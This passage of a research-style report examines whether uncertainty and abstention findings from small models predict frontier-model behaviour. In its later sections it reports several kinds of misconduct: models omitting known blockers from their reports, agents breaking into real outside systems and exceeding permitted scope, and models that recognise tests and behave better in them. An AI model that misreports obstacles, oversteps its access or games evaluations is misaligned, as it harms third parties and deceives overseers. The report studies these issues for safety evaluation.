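| Tülu 3 after checkable rewards | 0.51 | 0.66 | Not tested |

The larger Tülu model's recall was 0.14 or 0.15 higher at every stage. Size therefore made a large difference under Tülu's post-training but none under Meta's, even though both started from the same base models. However, Tülu's training data includes part of CoCoNot, a collection of questions that models should decline, and AbstentionBench uses other questions from the same collection. The larger Tülu model may have learned more from the CoCoNot questions in its training data than the smaller one did.

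Post-training affected recall about as much as model size did, or more. Meta's post-training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's recall by 0.22, while going from 8 to 70 billion parameters without post-training added 0.05. A researcher who measured abstention in a base model would have learned little about the assistant Meta built from it.

Post-training doesn't always improve abstention. In Tülu, training on example answers sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, perhaps because few of the examples were of that kind. Average abstention recall also fell by 0.01 to 0.02 after the reinforcement learning stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers trains a model to answer even when it should abstain, but the drop was small and came from runs with a single random seed.

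Calibration can change in the opposite direction from abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of the MMLU exam questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Model size cannot explain the change, because both measurements come from the same network. ECE was calculated here from the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to lettered answers, which ordinary users never see. GPT-4 could therefore have become worse calibrated by this measure and still become more willing to admit ignorance in words.

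### Reasoning training

Two comparisons show a much larger drop after reasoning training. When DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Recall was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning version of the same model. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which is the mean of these two differences in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drops were 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points.

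This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it may appear, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning and neither was then rewarded for correct answers. AbstentionBench isolates that kind of reward stage only in its Tülu comparison, where the drop was tiny. Imitating solutions to solvable problems might be enough to teach a model to treat every problem as solvable.

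The test procedure may also have contributed. The researchers let the reasoning models think for up to 4,000 tokens, then added a "Final Answer" cue to make them conclude. The cue could have pushed these models to commit to an answer, while the ordinary models responded to the question without it.

Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy but made it worse at abstaining on unanswerable word problems. OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model, didn't follow this pattern. Its abstention recall on science questions with missing context was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Across all datasets it averaged 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. It is therefore doubtful that results from the two open models apply even to a commercial reasoning model of their own time.

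### Doubt in the reasoning but not in the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues normally showed the judge only the final answer. When they included the reasoning, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, including when the model went on to answer firmly. But it also found more doubt about questions the model could answer, especially with s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Some of the doubt in s1.1's reasoning may therefore be a habit of style.

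Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five reasoning models flawed mathematics problems, such as one that used the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but four of the five abstained on fewer than half the problems. Some invented the missing facts, while others kept returning to the same gap until they ran out of tokens.

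The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer straight away. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone round in circles, it would have said "I don't know" at some point along the way. Linear probes on the models' internal activity could also tell flawed problems from sound ones, mostly with an accuracy above 80% by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues used these probes to monitor the reasoning and encourage abstention when a probe detected a flaw:

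| Model | Abstention on flawed problems | With monitoring | Accuracy on sound problems | With monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Before monitoring, the larger model abstained more in both Qwen series, which is further evidence that size can help. Training mattered at least as much, since Qwen3-8B abstained more than the 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained. With monitoring, the models differed much less.

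This is one of the more encouraging results for research on small models. A model's abstention rate depends heavily on how its developer trained it, but the ability to detect a flaw seems more widely shared. A method for reading that ability from internal activity might transfer to a larger system with a completely different abstention rate. But the study doesn't test this at frontier size, because all five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

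### Predicting success before and during a task

An agent (a system that takes actions, such as editing files, as well as answering) needs to predict whether it can finish a task before a failure does damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python problems. The models gave their estimates before trying the problems, with hidden reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve them first.

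Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC better than chance. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Still, most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

A model's forecasts can look poor because its performance is random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular answer is right from the chance that the model would get the question right if asked again, much as P(True) differs from P(IK). If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, 0.6 is a perfect forecast of its ability. Checked against a single attempt, the same forecast has an average Brier score of

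0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

which is barely better than the 0.25 for always guessing 50%. A fine-tuned BERT gives the same label each time, so for BERT the two quantities are identical. A forecasting method developed on BERT has never had to deal with this difference.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. The model saw the results of the contracts it had accepted before deciding on the next. If it accepts a share a of the contracts it can solve and a share b of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

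profit = (a − b) / 2

Accepting everything earns nothing. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others earns 20 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but becoming more selective let it use the ranking ability it already had. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Every model in the experiment, including these two, still predicted success too often despite having seen its own failures.

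The last experiment used 499 software repair tasks, each with up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and then rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT 4o, the weakest of the ten models tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

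Extrapolating from small classifiers would have missed this, because a classifier doesn't work through a task in steps. An agent's confidence after one step and its confidence after 50 are separate measurements, and they may rank two agents differently.

### LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study, with the analysis plan fixed in advance, in which eleven models stated their confidence on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but they were underconfident on the easiest sets. Their confidence, like that of the program that always gives "90%", changed too little with the difficulty of the questions to match their accuracy.

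Five of the sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. The sixth, LifeEval, changes only the difficulty. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then asks for the likeliest age at death and the probability that this guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from United States life tables:

p = Σ S_i × q_i

Here i runs over the ages in the allowed range, S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. If a guess of 80 covers ages 79 to 81, and 3.2%, 3.3% and 3.3% of deaths in the tables occur at those ages, the right confidence is 9.8%.

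With a range of one year either way, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years either way, they were underconfident: their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The last column in the table measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. A model whose confidence adjusts fully to difficulty scores 0, and one whose confidence never changes scores about 1.

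| Model | Average confidence | True probability | ECE | Growth with difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

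The larger Llama was more accurate than the smaller one, but its confidence rose by more than its accuracy, so its calibration was worse. Reasoning models were much better calibrated as a group, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the rest. Many of these comparisons mix old and new models. The two DeepSeek models are the fairest pair because they share a base model, and their ECEs differ by a factor of four.

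This seems to contradict Barkan's results, where reasoning didn't help, and AbstentionBench, where it did harm. The results probably differ because the uncertainty in LifeEval, about when a stranger will die, is aleatoric, and the right probability can be calculated. A model that reasons can estimate a survival curve and add up the years, but it can't look up the chance that it will fail to repair a piece of software. Good calibration on LifeEval therefore shows skill with probabilities, and only indirectly shows whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge.

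The exclusions also matter a little. Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut one set of logic questions from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words like "maybe". Those responses were few, but AbstentionBench rewards such hedging.

### What developers report about the newest models

None of these three studies covers a model released in 2026. Much of the evidence on the leading systems of late 2026 comes from their developers, who choose the tests.

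Those tests have moved away from calibration. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on hallucinations takes up about a page, while the section on whether outsiders can follow the model's reasoning takes up nearly 30. The hallucination section covers performance on cases that users had flagged. These aren't a random sample of questions, so the error rate on them is a poor guide to the error rate in everyday use. The card also includes a test with a broken search tool under the heading of deception, which treats a failure to mention uncertainty as a matter of honesty as well as knowledge.

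OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a setback of this kind. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of its tests "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

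An uncertainty detector might not have helped here. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the finding that the models omitted *known* obstacles, and a model that has just failed to open a file has little to be uncertain about. The fault is in what it reports to the user, which no experiment on BERT's probabilities could have revealed. The Codex instructions also affected the omission rate, so that rate describes a model and its instructions together. In AbstentionBench, too, a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without adding many needless refusals.

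Outsiders can't tell why GPT-6.2 got worse at this. Developers change the training data, the post-training and often the size between releases, and they disclose little about these changes. Comparing successive releases from one company therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Tülu comparison is far more informative about causes, even though its models are much weaker.

### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

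Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

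The situation was new because what the models saw conflicted with what they had been told in their instructions. The detectors from the small-model literature would probably miss this kind of novelty. A login page or a software repository looks much the same whether it is real or simulated, so its text would have an ordinary perplexity and its vectors would lie near familiar ones.

Instructions can outweigh evidence. Suppose the instructions leave an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and it then sees something 20 times as likely in the real world. The odds that its surroundings are real rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 80%. An agent that acts on whichever explanation is more likely would continue after the first clue, although a 17% chance of attacking a real company is far too high.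 So an agent can fail by misjudging the evidence or by taking an unacceptable risk after judging it correctly.

Testers could separate these faults by borrowing Barkan's method and asking an agent after every step how likely it is that its surroundings are real. If the estimate stays low as clues that they are real accumulate, the agent is misjudging the evidence. If the estimate rises and the agent continues anyway, better novelty detection won't fix the problem.

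### Models that recognize a test

Conversely, a model that correctly recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The lower rate could be a large improvement, or GPT-6 Astra may have behaved well in order to pass. Transformer, a news publication, noted that the model was remarkably aware of being evaluated. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

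The effect on a score could be large. For example, a model might admit its uncertainty 90% of the time in conversations it classifies as tests and 50% of the time in others. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will score 82%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will see a rate of 52%. A newer version that recognizes every test would score 90% without admitting uncertainty to users any more often.

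There is no direct evidence that this happens with abstention, and the size of the effect in any released model is unknown. The published signs that models recognize tests come mainly from tests of misbehaviour. But AbstentionBench uses public datasets, and a word problem with its first half missing doesn't look much like a real request, so a capable model might well recognize it as a test.

Making tests resemble real work should help. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating the coding work that OpenAI's staff give to Codex. Comparing a model's behaviour in such a simulation with its behaviour on an obvious benchmark would give some idea of how much recognising a test affects what the model does. Small older models can't replace this comparison, because there is no evidence that BERT or GPT-2 changes its behaviour when it is being tested.

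## Can small-model results predict large-model results?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who compared results from a small model and a larger one. But someone choosing a detector for a new frontier system may have only the small-model results. Other areas of language model research face the same problem, and some have tested how often predictions based on small models are correct.

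### Old failures and current models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers often present the failures of older systems as limits of current ones. Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who used a simple program to alter examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Many of the best systems of the time failed on the altered examples, but people did not. Years later, researchers were still citing the result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although it predates BERT.

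The table gives F1 scores on the original test and two altered versions. F1 measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Model | Year | Original | Harder altered version | Easier altered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder version, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points in 2017 to 31 for XLNet two years later. Using the 2017 figure to predict XLNet's errors would have overestimated them by a factor of two. It would still have been right to predict that altering the text lowers the score, since XLNet lost 20 points.

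Bowman also sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, so some delay is reasonable, but switching to a newer model was often easy. DeBERTa, for example, works with almost the same code as BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning from a few examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

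Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Such a test design can distort calibration results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the test's designers then discard half of the questions it got right, 40 right and 20 wrong answers remain. Accuracy falls to 67% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.13, although the model hasn't changed. This kind of selection may explain some of the large calibration error that Desai and Durrett measured on HellaSwag, whose designers set out to make it hard for pretrained models.

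### Old successes

Bowman's rule covers only failures because it assumes that developers deliberately reproduce successes from one generation of models to the next. That assumption is fair for reading comprehension, which developers work to improve, but much less safe for detectors. Developers don't usually train models so that cosine distance or semantic entropy will keep working on them, so a detector that did well on GPT-2 could stop working on later models.

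Wrongly assuming that a detector works on large models is also the more dangerous mistake, because users may then rely on a detector that fails to warn them. With the opposite mistake, researchers miss an opportunity to use a detector that works.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares black-box methods, which need only a model's outputs, on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Some of the methods were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on GPT-5-mini than on the other three. One possible reason is that GPT-5-mini's wording of the same answer varies more, and methods based on similarity between samples can't always tell varied wording from real disagreement.

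The same evaluation includes SteerConf, which uses prompts that push the model towards more or less confidence. It separated right answers from wrong ones best on the two Qwen models. Its calibration was relatively poor on GPT-5-mini, which a test on Qwen3-4B wouldn't have revealed. The likely cause is that GPT-5-mini lowered its confidence too much in response to the prompt asking for the least confidence.

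Larger models can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports better uncertainty estimates for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma than for the 7-billion-parameter one, and suggests that stronger models make fewer but subtler errors. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones:

| Model | Errors per 100 answers | Obvious | Subtle | Share caught | Errors missed |
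| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 40 | 30 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Large | 10 | 1 | 9 | 54% | 4.6 |

Users of the large model still encounter fewer undetected errors. But telling them that the detector "catches 80% of errors", as it does for the small model, would badly mislead them.

Detection doesn't always get harder as models get larger. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, a measure of detection accuracy with one fixed threshold rose from 65.3 for the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 to 70.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

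### What small models make possible

The most obvious advantage of small models is that they take less compute to train. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of that number. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one training run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics card. A researcher can therefore train the same model many times with different random seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance. Other groups can also repeat the whole experiment exactly, which may be impossible with a commercial model because its developer can change or withdraw it at any time.

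Control over the training data may be even more valuable for novelty detection. A researcher who trains a small model from scratch can remove every document about a subject and so know that the subject is new to the model. Outsiders can only guess whether a subject is new to a frontier system.

Small models also let researchers separate the causes of an improvement. Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) complain in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* that each new language model differs from earlier ones in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. They compare this to a trial in which patients take one drug ten times a day and the other only twice.

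As a demonstration, they retrained BERT and two earlier models it had beaten, GPT-1 and ELMo. They used BERT's training data and network design for all three, with about 110 million parameters per network, and tuned each model a similar amount. Their version of ELMo combines two of these networks, which read in opposite directions. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

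| Model | As originally published | Retrained under matched conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2. Most of the original lead had come from the network design, training data and fine-tuning method rather than from predicting hidden words. The GPT-1 average may be slightly too high, because it includes a score of 87.4% on MNLI, which is higher than even the larger BERT's original score. If the true MNLI score is nearer 82%, as it is for closely related models, BERT's lead over GPT-1 is about 3.3 points instead of 2.6.

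The comparison of RoBERTa with LLaMA lacked this kind of control, but matching the conditions takes a lot of compute even for small models. Nityasya and colleagues used about 9,800 GPU hours, roughly the compute needed to train BERT ten times.

Their results also show that a ranking can reverse when only the amount of training changes, even in a carefully controlled comparison. A pair of GPT-1 models reading in opposite directions beat BERT by 1.1 points after a fifth of the training but lost by 1.7 points after the full training. Frontier models train on thousands of times as much text as BERT did.

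*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms from the social sciences. Experiments on small models have high internal validity, meaning that a measured difference has the supposed cause. Their weakness is external validity, or whether the same effect occurs at the target size. Only a test on a larger model can settle that. Comparisons of released models have the opposite problem, because they can include models of the target size but rarely isolate a single change.

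König and colleagues assume that a small stand-in undergoes the same treatment and the same measurement as the large model. Experiments with BERT often break this assumption. A probability over two sentiment labels is a different kind of quantity from an assistant's uncertainty about a paragraph it has written, so a larger BERT wouldn't remove the mismatch.

### When the small model is the product

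Small-model results don't need to carry over to larger models if the small model is the one people will use. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested uncertainty methods on a multilingual BERT that classifies text as simple or complex. They chose BERT because earlier work, including their own, had found that larger generative models don't consistently beat it at text classification, and because it needs much less computing.

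On text from the same collection as the training data, leaving out the 10% of cases with the lowest softmax confidence raised the classifier's F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class's texts that the classifier finds. Softmax confidence often performed nearly as well as the best method. Scoring one portion of the test data took about 1.6 seconds with softmax and 21 seconds with dropout sampling, which ran the model 20 times. For a model this small, the extra time may well be worthwhile.

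The methods were less reliable on text from other sources and in new languages. Abstaining helped less, and with the distance-based methods it sometimes lowered F1. Dropout sampling remained comparatively reliable. The organization that deploys this classifier would still need to test it on its own kind of text, even though the experiment used the same model.

A small model is also the right test subject when it works alongside a large one, as DeBERTa does in semantic entropy.

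### Forecasts from small training runs

Developers have long used small models to plan large training runs, so there is some record of how well small-model results predict large-model results. The studies in this section forecast training failures, prediction loss and accuracy on ordinary tests. None measured uncertainty or novelty detection, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

The most impressive forecast is of a training failure in attention layers, which compute scores that decide how much each token draws on the others. If the scores become very large, each token attends to just one other token and training breaks down. Teams had seen this failure in large models but not in small ones with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced it in small models by raising the learning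 rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. A remedy others had developed for large models also worked on the small ones.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a failure. In the models they had already trained, every run whose highest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed. They used a curve fitted to the smaller models to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it failed, and its highest attention score was close to the forecast. The method applies to failures that develop slowly, and they didn't study sudden spikes in the loss.

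The forecast worked because it was based on an internal quantity with a known link to the failure. Researchers could make a similar forecast about uncertainty if they found an internal signal that changes steadily with model size and limits how well a detector works. The unknown-name features are a candidate, although their activity on new songs varied between model families.

Choosing between options is closer to the problem of choosing a detector. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 different collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They ranked the collections by how well the small models did on ten tests, then checked the ranking against the 1-billion-parameter models:

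decision accuracy = pairs ranked in the right order / all pairs

The ranking of the 25 collections at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The small models took about 2% of the compute needed for the large ones. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several sizes, and none was more efficient than copying the ranking from one small size.

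How well small runs predicted rankings depended heavily on the test. Very small runs could predict rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely predictable until the runs were almost as large as the target. On two programming tests, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative. Measuring instead the probability they gave to the correct solution raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%, but the same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

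A comparison of small detectors could also record a continuous score instead of whether the model declined to answer. But *DataDecide* tested predictions from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, only about a sevenfold increase, while Kimi K3 uses about 70 times as many parameters per token as the largest GPT-2 has in total.

The training settings of the small models matter too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used the small GPT-2 and two models of similar size to rank collections of training data. The rank correlation with larger models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three small models at much lower rates. Someone who tried only the standard rates could have wrongly concluded that the small models were inherently poor predictors.

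Forecasting accuracy is harder than forecasting which option will perform best. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula based on prediction loss. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy or showed no trend.

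Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On CoQA, changing the text used to measure prediction loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues report more hopeful results for prediction loss itself. They fitted trends to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those trends on models with up to 268 million. The trend was not visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but it was clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, so poor tuning can hide a regular trend.

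Even these well-tuned trends became unreliable when extended much further. Trends from independent sets of 128 runs agreed near the data and then diverged. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the one that did worse at the tested sizes would eventually win under one reasonable assumption about the lowest achievable loss, but never under another. Lourie, Cho and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because models with the same loss can have different abilities if they learned from different data. GPT-2 and a current frontier system learned from different data, so the method does not cover comparisons between them.

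### A direct test of transfer

Researchers could test whether uncertainty methods transfer from small models to large ones by training a family of decoders on the same data. The models might have 150 million, 400 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, plus a 70-billion-parameter model evaluated only at the end. Each size would need its own tuning. Training the smaller models with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Training an encoder on the same data at the two smallest sizes would show how much of any difference comes from BERT's design.

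Before training, the researchers would remove a few subjects from the data so that questions about them would certainly be new to every model. They would then test all the methods on the same questions, with the same answer lengths and sampling temperatures, because changing these has reversed rankings before. Each model should also judge the same set of answers, as in Kadavath's cross-test.

The test would need many questions. If a model gets half of 1,000 questions right and a method has an AUROC of 0.8, the AUROC's standard error is about 0.014. With 278 questions, the number in the long-answer tests by Seifi and colleagues, it would be about 0.027. Comparing methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but separating methods whose AUROCs differ by 0.01 would still take thousands of questions.

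Before anyone ran the large model, the researchers would publish their predictions. The separate forecasts might look like this:

| What might carry over | Example of a forecast for the large model | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score | P(True) will have an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 | Whether the result falls in that range |
| Direction of an effect | P(True) will do better than it did at 8 billion parameters | Whether the gain exceeds the noise |
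| Ranking of methods | P(True) will beat semantic entropy | Share of method pairs in the right order |
| Mechanism | A feature for unknown subjects will contribute to the detector's success | Whether removing the feature lowers the AUROC |

The ranking check should skip methods that are practically tied, because their order is arbitrary. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) leaves out differences no larger than the noise before calculating a rank correlation. It also points out that a forecast can get the ranking right while distorting the gaps between scores, so the exact scores need a separate check. With eight methods there are 28 pairs, and random guessing would get 14 right on average. A harder baseline, suggested by the results from *DataDecide*, is to copy the ranking from the 8-billion-parameter model, and a more complicated forecast is worth using only if it beats that.

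The final step would be to post-train models of every size with the same procedure and repeat the tests. Suppose a method's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.65 when a small model is post-trained, and the large base model scores 0.80. The simplest forecast for the large model after post-training is 0.75. If the result is 0.60, the effect of post-training depends on size, and neither the base models nor the small post-trained model would have revealed this alone. The abstention results for Llama 3.1 are already a sign of this, since the larger model abstained more than the smaller one after Tülu's post-training but not after Meta's.

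Training a 70-billion-parameter model for this purpose would be too expensive for most universities. They could instead use an existing family of open models with well-documented training data and record their predictions before testing the largest one, although they could not remove subjects from the data. Only the developer of a frontier system could run the whole test on it. The developer could publish its predictions before the system's release and the results afterwards without disclosing the model's parameters.
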